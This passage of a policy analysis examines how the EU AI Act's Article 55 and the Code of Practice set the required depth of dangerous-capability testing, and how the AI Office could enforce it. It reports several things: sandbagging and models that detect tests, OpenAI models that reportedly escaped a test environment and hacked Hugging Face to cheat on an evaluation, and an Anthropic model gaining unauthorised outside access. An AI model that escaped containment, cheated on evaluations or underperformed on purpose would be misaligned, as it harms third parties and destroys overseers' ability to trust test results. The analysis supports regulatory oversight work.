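| Elicitation | Professional hacking tools and carefully developed prompts | The same, plus fine-tuning |
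| Open-ended red-teaming | One week | Six weeks |
| Time for internal and outside evaluators | 20 business days | 60 business days |
| Total cost | €200,000 | €4 million |

The low spender's plan costs little, but it is not careless. The developer would break the Code if it saved more money by testing the model without hacking tools, because likely misusers can easily get such tools and the testing has to match what they could do. It would also break the Code if it dropped outside evaluators to meet its launch date, or relied on the two fixed tests without any open-ended work. In each case, the AI Office could cite a specific provision without having to prove what other developers do.

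Whether the low spender must fine-tune the model in testing is a closer question. If customers could fine-tune the model or download its weights, misusers could too, and the low spender would have to fine-tune it as well. Customers can do neither here, so the low spender can argue that its elicitation already matches what misusers could do. The AI Office probably has the better argument, because matching misusers is only the minimum and Appendix 3 lists fine-tuning among the ways to reach a state-of-the-art level of elicitation.

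The low spender might also try to lower the minimum by assuming an unskilled attacker. The Code makes this difficult because its definition of cyber risk covers models that increase the impact of an attack as well as those that help newcomers. Its rules on protecting models from theft describe a hostile group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Those rules do not govern elicitation, but an official could reasonably ask why a provider would defend its servers against such a group and then test its model as if only amateurs would misuse it.

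The Code does not settle whether the low spender must make 100 attempts instead of 10, add CyberGym, or test for 60 days instead of 20. Both companies use recent, published tests, and "state of the art" does not specify how many times to run them. Mougan and colleagues treat this as a question of proportionality. In their analysis, each of the three hacking tests can provide a level of information that the other two cannot match at lower cost, so choosing between them requires weighing information against burden, which they call a "normative judgment".

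They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are unclear or point to a higher risk. If both models fail almost every task in HonestCyberEval, even with good elicitation, the low spender has a strong case for stopping early. But if both models pass it easily and solve 40% of the tasks in BountyBench, and both companies have set their danger level at 50%, the low spender has a margin of only ten percentage points to cover whatever fine-tuning and another 90 attempts might reveal. That looks thin, and the AI Office could fairly ask for more testing or a wider margin. If both models had scored 15% on BountyBench, the same plan might be enough.

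The high spender's results could also count against the low spender. If fine-tuning and extra attempts raised the score of the high spender's model from 40% to 55%, the low spender would have good reason to doubt its own result for a similar model. But if the high spender keeps the details confidential, only the AI Office, which receives both Model Reports, could make the comparison.

A company's resources matter less, and the Code holds small companies to the same standard of testing as large ones. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of a test relative to the provider's size and capacity, and consider how far the provider created its own constraints. A launch date that the company chose would presumably count for little.

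### Providers that did not sign

By early 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had not signed at all. Article 55 binds all of them if their models carry systemic risk, but companies that have not signed the Code must show compliance in another way.

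A provider that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to supply five random samples or follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" only for the Safety and Security chapter, so a non-signatory can also argue that Article 55 uses the phrase in a more traditional sense that doesn't require providers to go beyond best practice. If that argument succeeded, signatories would have voluntarily accepted a stricter standard than the law imposes on their competitors. Signing does give them an official list of measures they can cite to defend their testing, although following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

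A non-signatory would still find it hard to ignore the Code's minimum requirements. If most leading developers match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers because the Code requires it, doing so becomes accepted practice. It would then count as state of the art even under the cautious definitions used for medical devices and technical standards. A non-signatory could use different methods, but it would need a good explanation for testing its model with fewer tools than a likely misuser would have.

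## How far developers' testing practices agree

The leading AI developers test for most of the same dangers and use several of the same elicitation techniques. They differ much more over which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and what result permits a release. The practices they share could support a minimum level of testing, but their approaches vary too much to provide a complete shared benchmark.

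### What company documents have in common

Most of the evidence comes from documents that the companies publish. A safety framework sets out how a company plans to manage catastrophic risks, and a system card reports the tests of a particular model. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched both kinds of document from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The drafters were therefore mostly asking for things that some companies already claimed to do. But this is weak evidence that companies test alike, because two companies can both write about elicitation even if one spends a day on it and the other a month.

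*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the strongest commitment among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. A duty based on typical commitments would therefore require about a third as much as one based on the best existing commitments. In risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to testing, the median was 17% and the best commitments combined would score 39%. The scores measure commitments, so a company that tests thoroughly but commits to little would score badly.

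In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight companies disclosed about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their techniques. The Institute found no mention of any techniques from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* repeated the comparison with nine companies and evidence up to June 2026. By then Meta had published a detailed account and xAI had disclosed one technique. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which was new to the comparison, had disclosed none.

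The Institute acknowledges that a company may do more testing than it reports. But competitors cannot follow a practice that nobody has described, and a regulator cannot easily cite it. For now, any measure based on published practice would mostly reflect four American companies and, to a lesser extent, xAI, whose testing one of the Institute's reviewers criticised for "gaping holes".

### Agreement on the four questions of scope

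Companies agree most about which risks to test for. All five that describe their testing check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons and whether it can hack. A year earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for such dangers. Of the five, all but xAI also test whether a model could speed up AI research.

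Developers agree less about testing for manipulation. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or polarise a country, and Google DeepMind studied how far Gemini could change people's beliefs. The Institute found no manipulation tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. The Code may narrow this difference, since it requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to show how the company meets the Code, now includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

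The companies also share a weakness. Most of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A standard based on common practice would include this weakness as well as the companies' strengths.

The companies' testing methods are more alike for biology than for AI research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all used the virology benchmark VCT, and OpenAI used a similar set of questions. None of the nine companies ran a trial with people on the model that the Future of Life Institute examined. However, Anthropic had run one on the previous version of Claude, and Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from an outside trial that included an older Gemini model. If common practice set the legal standard, developers would not have to run such trials even for the gravest biological risks.

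To judge whether a model could automate AI research, Google DeepMind used five of the seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out two that required internet access. OpenAI's tests included 41 real bugs from its own experiments. Anthropic ran similar tests but based its decision instead on whether AI progress had doubled in speed and on a senior official's judgement of whether the model could replace the company's researchers. These methods could easily give different answers about the same model.

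The companies use similar techniques to bring out a model's abilities, but the effort varies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave their models tools and extra computing time or attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI also tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The Institute lists no company that fine-tuned its model on dangerous tasks. The low-spending provider in the earlier example could therefore argue that not fine-tuning was normal in the industry.

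The table sets out what the Institute recorded about hacking tests.

| Company and model | Main tests | Attempts | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Cybench, CyberGym, attacks on the Firefox browser | Success on a single attempt, with 10 trials of each Cybench task | Similar to the previous model; no formal threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Its own hacking challenges, CVE-Bench, simulated networks | Success within 12 attempts on its own challenges; single attempts on CVE-Bench | "High", but below "Critical" |
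| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own set of 50 challenges and a harder set | Not listed | Above its alert threshold, but below its critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Cybench and other challenges | Success within 1 to 30 attempts on Cybench | "Moderate" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Cybench, questions about hacking | Not listed | No risk level |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any outside evaluator before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. This is shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days. Anthropic and Meta did not specify a period.

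Developers' practices agree least on when to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. But outsiders can use a threshold only if it is clear what evidence would show that a model has crossed it. All 12 frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

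Developers reached different conclusions about their models' biology risks. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and kept stronger safeguards. Meta added safeguards because it could not rule out that its model would contribute substantially to an attack. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below even its alert threshold, because the model's instructions for critical stages were not novel or complete enough. Gemini may have been less capable than the other models, but the companies set different thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether the models differed or only the rules for judging them.

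The testers may not make the final decision either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, allows the company's leaders to approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

### How the test set-up changes the score

The differences in attempts are larger than they look. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

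1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*

This gives 10% for one attempt, 72% for 12 and 96% for 30. The same model would look weak if a company reported single attempts and dangerous if it allowed 30. The larger number is usually more relevant to misuse because most attackers can try again, though repeated failures might alert a network's defenders.

Tools and instructions can matter as much as the number of attempts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but if a hacking test produced the same two scores and a company had set its danger level at 80%, the choice of set-up would decide whether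 the model crossed it.

The standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a skilled user could get from the model. A regulator judging whether testing was adequate would need both, and a description of how they differed.

Outsiders often cannot run the second kind of test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. Simula adds that similar practices are common across the industry and that Anthropic discloses more about its comparisons than OpenAI or Google. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common way to test dangerous capabilities, describes developers' existing results as separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile. A reader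 may be unable to tell which of two models is the better hacker even when both system cards report state-of-the-art hacking tests.

### Whether test results predict behaviour

Even if every company used the same set-up, the results might not predict what a model does after release. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should not rely on benchmark tests at all. They contrast benchmarks with car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should also withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a similar theory of language models, so a safe answer to one prompt does not guarantee a safe answer to a slightly different one.

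To demonstrate this, they took 160 requests from AIRBench, a collection of harmful questions that a safe model should refuse, and used software to present each one in 20 ways without changing its meaning. They gave every version to 11 models and collected 35,200 responses. Changes as small as switching between capital and lower-case letters led some models to give advice on suicide or drug smuggling. The safety score varied with the presentation by at least 5% for most models, and by as much as 20% for one, Mixtral 8x7B.

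The models were fairly small, and another AI model graded the answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for the most capable systems. The argument doesn't depend on the effect's exact size. If nobody knows which features of a prompt affect the answer, a tester cannot know which ones to vary.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead regulate AI by its use, requiring human oversight in high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, and warnings to users elsewhere. This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it is a poor substitute for testing a general-purpose model. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not working in a supervised field, and a warning would not stop them.

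A test can expose poor testing even if it cannot prove a model safe, which is a good reply to their argument about benchmark tests. If a developer reports that its model refused every harmful request, and a university group then gets dangerous answers by changing the capitalization, the group has shown that the developer's test missed something, though it has not measured the model's overall safety. Similarly, in the *Beyond Benchmarks* experiment, a developer that tried only one version of each prompt would have missed failures that the other 19 revealed. Article 55 requires adequate evaluation rather than proof of safety, so tests can help enforce it despite their limits.

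High scores also need careful interpretation, because written tests measure practical skill poorly. A model can answer difficult virology questions and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. Google DeepMind calls the gap between evaluations and real-world risk an open question. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained in 2025 that companies usually failed to explain how a given test related to the risk it was meant to measure. A provider that ran 50 tests without such an explanation would have shown effort, but not necessarily that the tests measured the relevant risks.

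*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. It calls for research into rare or suppressed abilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory. If that conclusion is right, some doubt about those risks will remain even when a provider follows the best available practice, and the law can't reasonably require the provider to eliminate it.

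A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it believes someone is examining it. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Ordinary elicitation may not help, since the model can hold back on every attempt. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

The leading companies agree that they should check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for it in a 24-hour review before using the model internally. Google DeepMind uses automated checks and has staff read records of its tests. OpenAI and Meta brought in Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models. But a clean result could mean either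 that the model was honest or that it concealed its behaviour well. A regulator could reasonably expect a provider to make such checks, but would struggle to say when the provider had done enough of them.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards.

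The policy that contains this clause has remained in use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework that described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still applied the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

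Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what other developers do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing and specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Some protections do not depend on competitors, including safeguards against helping people make known biological and chemical weapons.

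Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not convinced. They found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier pledges to pause, and warned of a race to the bottom.

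These clauses concern safeguards and pauses, but the same reasoning would be damaging if companies applied it to tests and the law judged them by common practice. Suppose three companies each spend six weeks testing a new model for biological risks. One cuts this to a week. In response, the second cuts its testing to two weeks, still more than its rival, and the third settles on three. All three have cut their testing by at least half, although the danger has not changed, and each can point to the others to show that its testing is normal.

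A private policy cannot directly change what Article 55 requires, but it could do so indirectly if "state of the art" meant whatever companies usually do. The court in the tugboat case avoided this problem by refusing to define the required care by custom. Basing the duty on what is known about testing also avoids it. Once testers have shown that six weeks of work finds dangers that one week misses, a regulator can still use that finding even if every company has gone back to one week.

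### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Published documents show only part of how companies test. In the June 2026 evidence, the Future of Life Institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Two agreements that autumn began to give outsiders a closer view. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

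OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, each within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

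Earlier work suggests that this kind of access can be useful. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who can talk to the testers and read their records could also learn why they chose ten attempts instead of a hundred, or stopped after a week, which system cards rarely explain. Because METR now works inside both companies, it may see differences between them that do not appear in any public document, though confidentiality will limit what it can tell either company or a regulator.

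The AI Office's January 2027 workshop will address many of the points these agreements had to settle. In its call, the European Commission asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, how to resolve disputes about scope, and when a company may redact or delay a report. It also asks whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, and whether individuals should rotate to keep them from growing too close to the company they examine.

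The organisers particularly want proposals from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon. There are very few such people, and most of the recent experience comes from arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office can learn from that experience, but treating terms negotiated by two companies as the state of the art for everyone would be risky.

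## What a case against an AI developer would have to prove

As of early December 2026, the AI Office had mostly asked questions publicly and had not announced a fine against any developer or a finding that one had breached Article 55. In a case about inadequate testing, it would have to prove both what the developer did and what the law required. Its powers are well suited to finding out what a developer did, but less useful for proving what the law required when experts disagree about how much testing is enough.

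### From questions to fines

The European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, prefers to begin with informal talks. On its help site for the Act, it calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must explain why it is asking, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It could ask, for example, how many attempts a developer allowed at each hacking task and who decided to stop.

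If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access the provider's employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the officials' activity. This access matters for elicitation because officials with only the public version of a model might be unable to fine-tune it or remove its refusals.

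The European Commission can then require measures under *Article 93*, but nothing in that article expressly lets it order a provider to run a particular test. It can require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but Article 55 is not on the list. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It could order better documentation of past tests, or threaten to restrict a model until the provider has done more. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding.

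Fines come last, and under *Article 101* the European Commission can set them at up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

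The same maximum applies to a provider that breaches the Act's rules on testing, misleads officials, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. A false answer about testing could therefore draw as large a fine as poor testing. It would also be easier to prove, because nobody would have to establish what the state of the art required. The Commission has used a similar power in merger control, fining Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp.

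Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. If there is an urgent and serious danger, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

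In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, commented on a draft of the procedure and asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection for models' security and more legal certainty. The final text gives providers more certainty about deadlines, access and confidentiality. But like the draft described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the final text creates no new substantive obligations, so it doesn't help a provider work out how much testing Article 55 requires.

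### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most of the requests went to companies not already in informal talks with the AI Office.

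Two incidents over the summer led to more pointed questions. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

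The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The European Commission says the Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that officials asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

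These questions are mainly about containment and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, also mentioned external evaluation, but no published request covers how much testing would have been enough. The Hugging Face incident raises a different problem, because a test itself caused the harm. A developer that gives a model better hacking tools and removes its refusals will measure its abilities more accurately, but it also needs stronger containment.

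An open letter summarised by Uuk urges EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. Its signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to check the evaluation results that providers report. That would take more staff than the AI Office has had. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 in the evaluation unit, about one for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission has been expanding its staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*,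 but an evaluation unit of this size could not run many large trials like Active Site's.

The Scientific Panel adds the expertise of 60 members, most of whom work in academia and all of whom serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 90*. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 votes if all the seats are filled. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information.

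The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must first consider their independence, including any contracts with AI providers in the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced testers, because the field is small. For example, the panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has an agreement to assess OpenAI from the inside.

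### The elements of a breach

To fine a provider under Article 55(1)(a), the Commission would have to show that the duty covered the model, that the provider's testing fell short of the duty, and that the provider was at least negligent. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone came to harm, because the duty is to test. A provider that skipped a test for hacking ability would be in breach even if its model later turned out to have little.

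Coverage is easy to prove for a recent model that is on sale in Europe and took far more than 10^25 operations to train. But lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches models that a company uses only internally, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI's technical report says that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, so the company could argue that the Act did not apply to that model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that internal models are out of scope. Article 55(1)(b) partly supports this warning because it covers systemic risks from a model's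 development as well as its sale.

Timing could also cause a dispute, because Article 55 took effect a year before the Commission could impose fines. If a provider tested a model badly in March 2026 and released it in April, it could object that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission might answer that the breach continued for as long as the model stayed on the market without adequate testing. The Commission would have a safer first case against a model released after 2 August 2026.

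Once the AI Office has established that the duty applies, it can reconstruct what a signatory did from its Model Report and its records under Measure 10.1 of the Code. It can also repeat the tests on the same model with more effort, using methods that testers knew about at release. If a hacking score rises from 10% to 50% when officials add ordinary tools, the provider will struggle to defend its original result.

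The hardest part is proving what the state of the art required. The table applies these elements to three invented providers. One ran no hacking tests, another ran a current test but gave its model no tools, and the last, the low spender from the earlier example, made ten attempts at each task.

| What the Commission must show | No hacking tests | Tests without tools | Low spender |
|---|---|---|---|
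| What the provider did | Its records contain no such tests | Its logs show prompts and no tools | Its records show competent tests |
| What the law required | Some current test of a major, recognised risk | Tools that likely misusers have | Disputed: experts could defend 10 attempts or 100 |
| Why it was negligent | The Code names the risk, and leading rivals test for it | Published work shows how much tools matter | Unclear, unless it knew that its tests missed a lot |
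| The provider's best answer | Good evidence that its model resembles one already found safe | A simple test was enough to rule out the risk | It used current tests and recorded its reasons |

The Commission should win the case about missing tests, and probably the one about missing tools. Neither requires it to say how much testing would have been ideal. It could also bring both cases against a company that had not signed the Code, since a hacking test run without tools is a poor way to identify a risk under any definition of the state of the art.

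The low spender's rival got a higher score by making more attempts and fine-tuning its model, but that doesn't prove that the low spender was in breach. If the rival kept its result secret, the low spender could not have known about it and was hardly negligent. If the rival published it well before the low spender's release, the Commission would have a much better case. Even then, showing that someone else had done more would not be enough, because each company that tested more thoroughly would put all its competitors in breach, including those whose testing was already good.

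Using a rival's confidential results as evidence is possible but awkward. Outside lawyers and technical experts for the accused company can normally read the full file under strict conditions, while its employees see only redacted versions. The experts could therefore check whether the two models were comparable, but they could not discuss the details with the staff who ran the company's tests.

### The argument that the duty cannot set the scope of testing

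The low spender could turn its defence into a general argument:

1. Setting the scope of testing requires amounts, such as the number of attempts at a task or the length of a trial.
2. "State of the art" describes methods, and a tester can apply the same method a little or a lot.
3. Without a shared measure, several amounts are defensible.
4. EU law forbids penalties that a company could not have foreseen.

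If all four claims are true, the Commission cannot fine a provider for choosing one defensible amount over another, and Article 55(1)(a) cannot set the scope of testing. The argument is sound for some disputes about amounts, but each claim has limits.

### Amounts that follow from a safety claim

How much a developer spends is only part of scope, and the duty can determine much of the rest, as the case about missing hacking tests shows. But the developer that spent little tested for the right risk with accepted methods, so the case against it depends on the amount it spent.

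The law need not supply these amounts itself, because some of them follow from what the provider wants its tests to show. Suppose a provider claims that its model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Its testers try 100 requests, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the probability that it refuses *n* requests in a row is

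(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a provider claims that its model fails less than 1 time in 1,000 because the model refused all 100 test requests. A model that failed exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass this test about 90% of the time, so the result barely supports the claim. The testers would need about 3,000 requests, all refused, to bring that probability down to 5%. If the provider claimed only a failure rate below 1 in 100, about 300 would be enough. The AI Office could therefore object that 100 requests were too few without knowing how many the provider's rivals use. It would only have to show that the tests did not support the provider's conclusion.

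This approach has two weaknesses. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough, and 5% is only a convention. The provider also writes the claim, so a cautious lawyer might replace "fewer than 1 in 1,000" with "we found no significant cause for concern". The Code limits this tactic by requiring measurable risk levels. A provider that had not signed the Code could be vaguer, but a conclusion too vague to guide any decision about safeguards would probably not serve the purpose of Article 55.

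The calculation also treats harmful requests as random draws, but a determined misuser would keep looking for one that works. The result is therefore a minimum, and it does not show how many weeks of red-teaming a model needs. The calculation can still produce a number without a shared measure.

### Methods that include an amount

When a protocol specifies an amount of testing, "state of the art" covers that amount as well as the method. If a hacking test calls for ten runs of each task, a provider that makes one run has not followed the protocol. Research can also show that a method fails below a certain amount. If several groups found that an hour of fine-tuning changed nothing but two days brought out a dangerous ability, a provider that stopped after an hour could not claim to have used the technique properly.

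For many methods, no such research exists. Red-teamers cannot predict how long it will take to find a new weakness, and an extra week may reveal nothing or something serious. For this kind of work, the low spender's claim is largely correct.

The Commission could try to avoid the phrase "state of the art" by relying on Article 55(1)(b), which omits it and requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A provider that tested too little to know whether its model was dangerous has arguably failed to assess the risk. This argument is useful where the provider followed an outdated protocol exactly. However, "assess" does not specify how much testing is required either, so it would not help the Commission choose between 20 days of testing and 60.

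### Amounts that nobody could defend

The Commission can penalise a provider for inadequate testing without deciding exactly how much testing was required. It needs only to show that the provider did less than any competent tester would defend. For example, it can penalise a provider that gave its model a single attempt at each hacking task over a weekend, even if experts disagree about whether ten attempts are enough. Similarly, a court can convict someone of driving at 150 kilometres an hour in thick fog without deciding whether the safe speed was 40 or 50.

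The AI Office can also ask any provider why it stopped testing when it did. Suppose two companies each stopped after ten attempts, one because its model's score had not risen since the sixth, and the other because its launch date had arrived. The first could defend stopping at ten much more easily.

A missing explanation doesn't prove that a company tested too little. The EU's courts give companies the benefit of the doubt when they review fines in competition cases, and would probably do the same for AI developers. The burden-of-proof rule in C-340/21 would help the Commission mainly against providers outside the Code.

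If the low spender had a plausible written explanation for its ten attempts, the Commission would face the contest between experts that Judge Tjoflat described in LabMD's case. The Commission can catch careless providers by making them justify their choices, but it can't use those justifications to decide between two careful providers.

### Fair warning before a fine

EU law protects companies from penalties they could not have foreseen. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids criminal punishment for an act that was not an offence at the time. The EU's courts apply the underlying principle to competition fines as well, which the law does not formally class as criminal. Companies must be able to work out what could expose them to a fine, with legal advice if necessary.

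The principle is less strict than the low spender argues. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had helped manufacturers of plastic additives run price-fixing cartels. The consultancy did not sell the additives, and it argued that it could not have foreseen a fine under a ban on anti-competitive agreements. The court held that it should have expected the ban to cover its conduct, even though the EU's courts had not yet ruled on the point when it acted.

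A large AI developer has good lawyers and some of the world's best testers, so it can foresee that releasing a model without testing a major risk would be unlawful. It would find it harder to predict that a court will reject ten attempts as too few when its own specialists and several independent ones think ten are enough. Article 101's negligence requirement gives it a second defence on the same facts, because a company that followed respectable expert advice was probably not careless.

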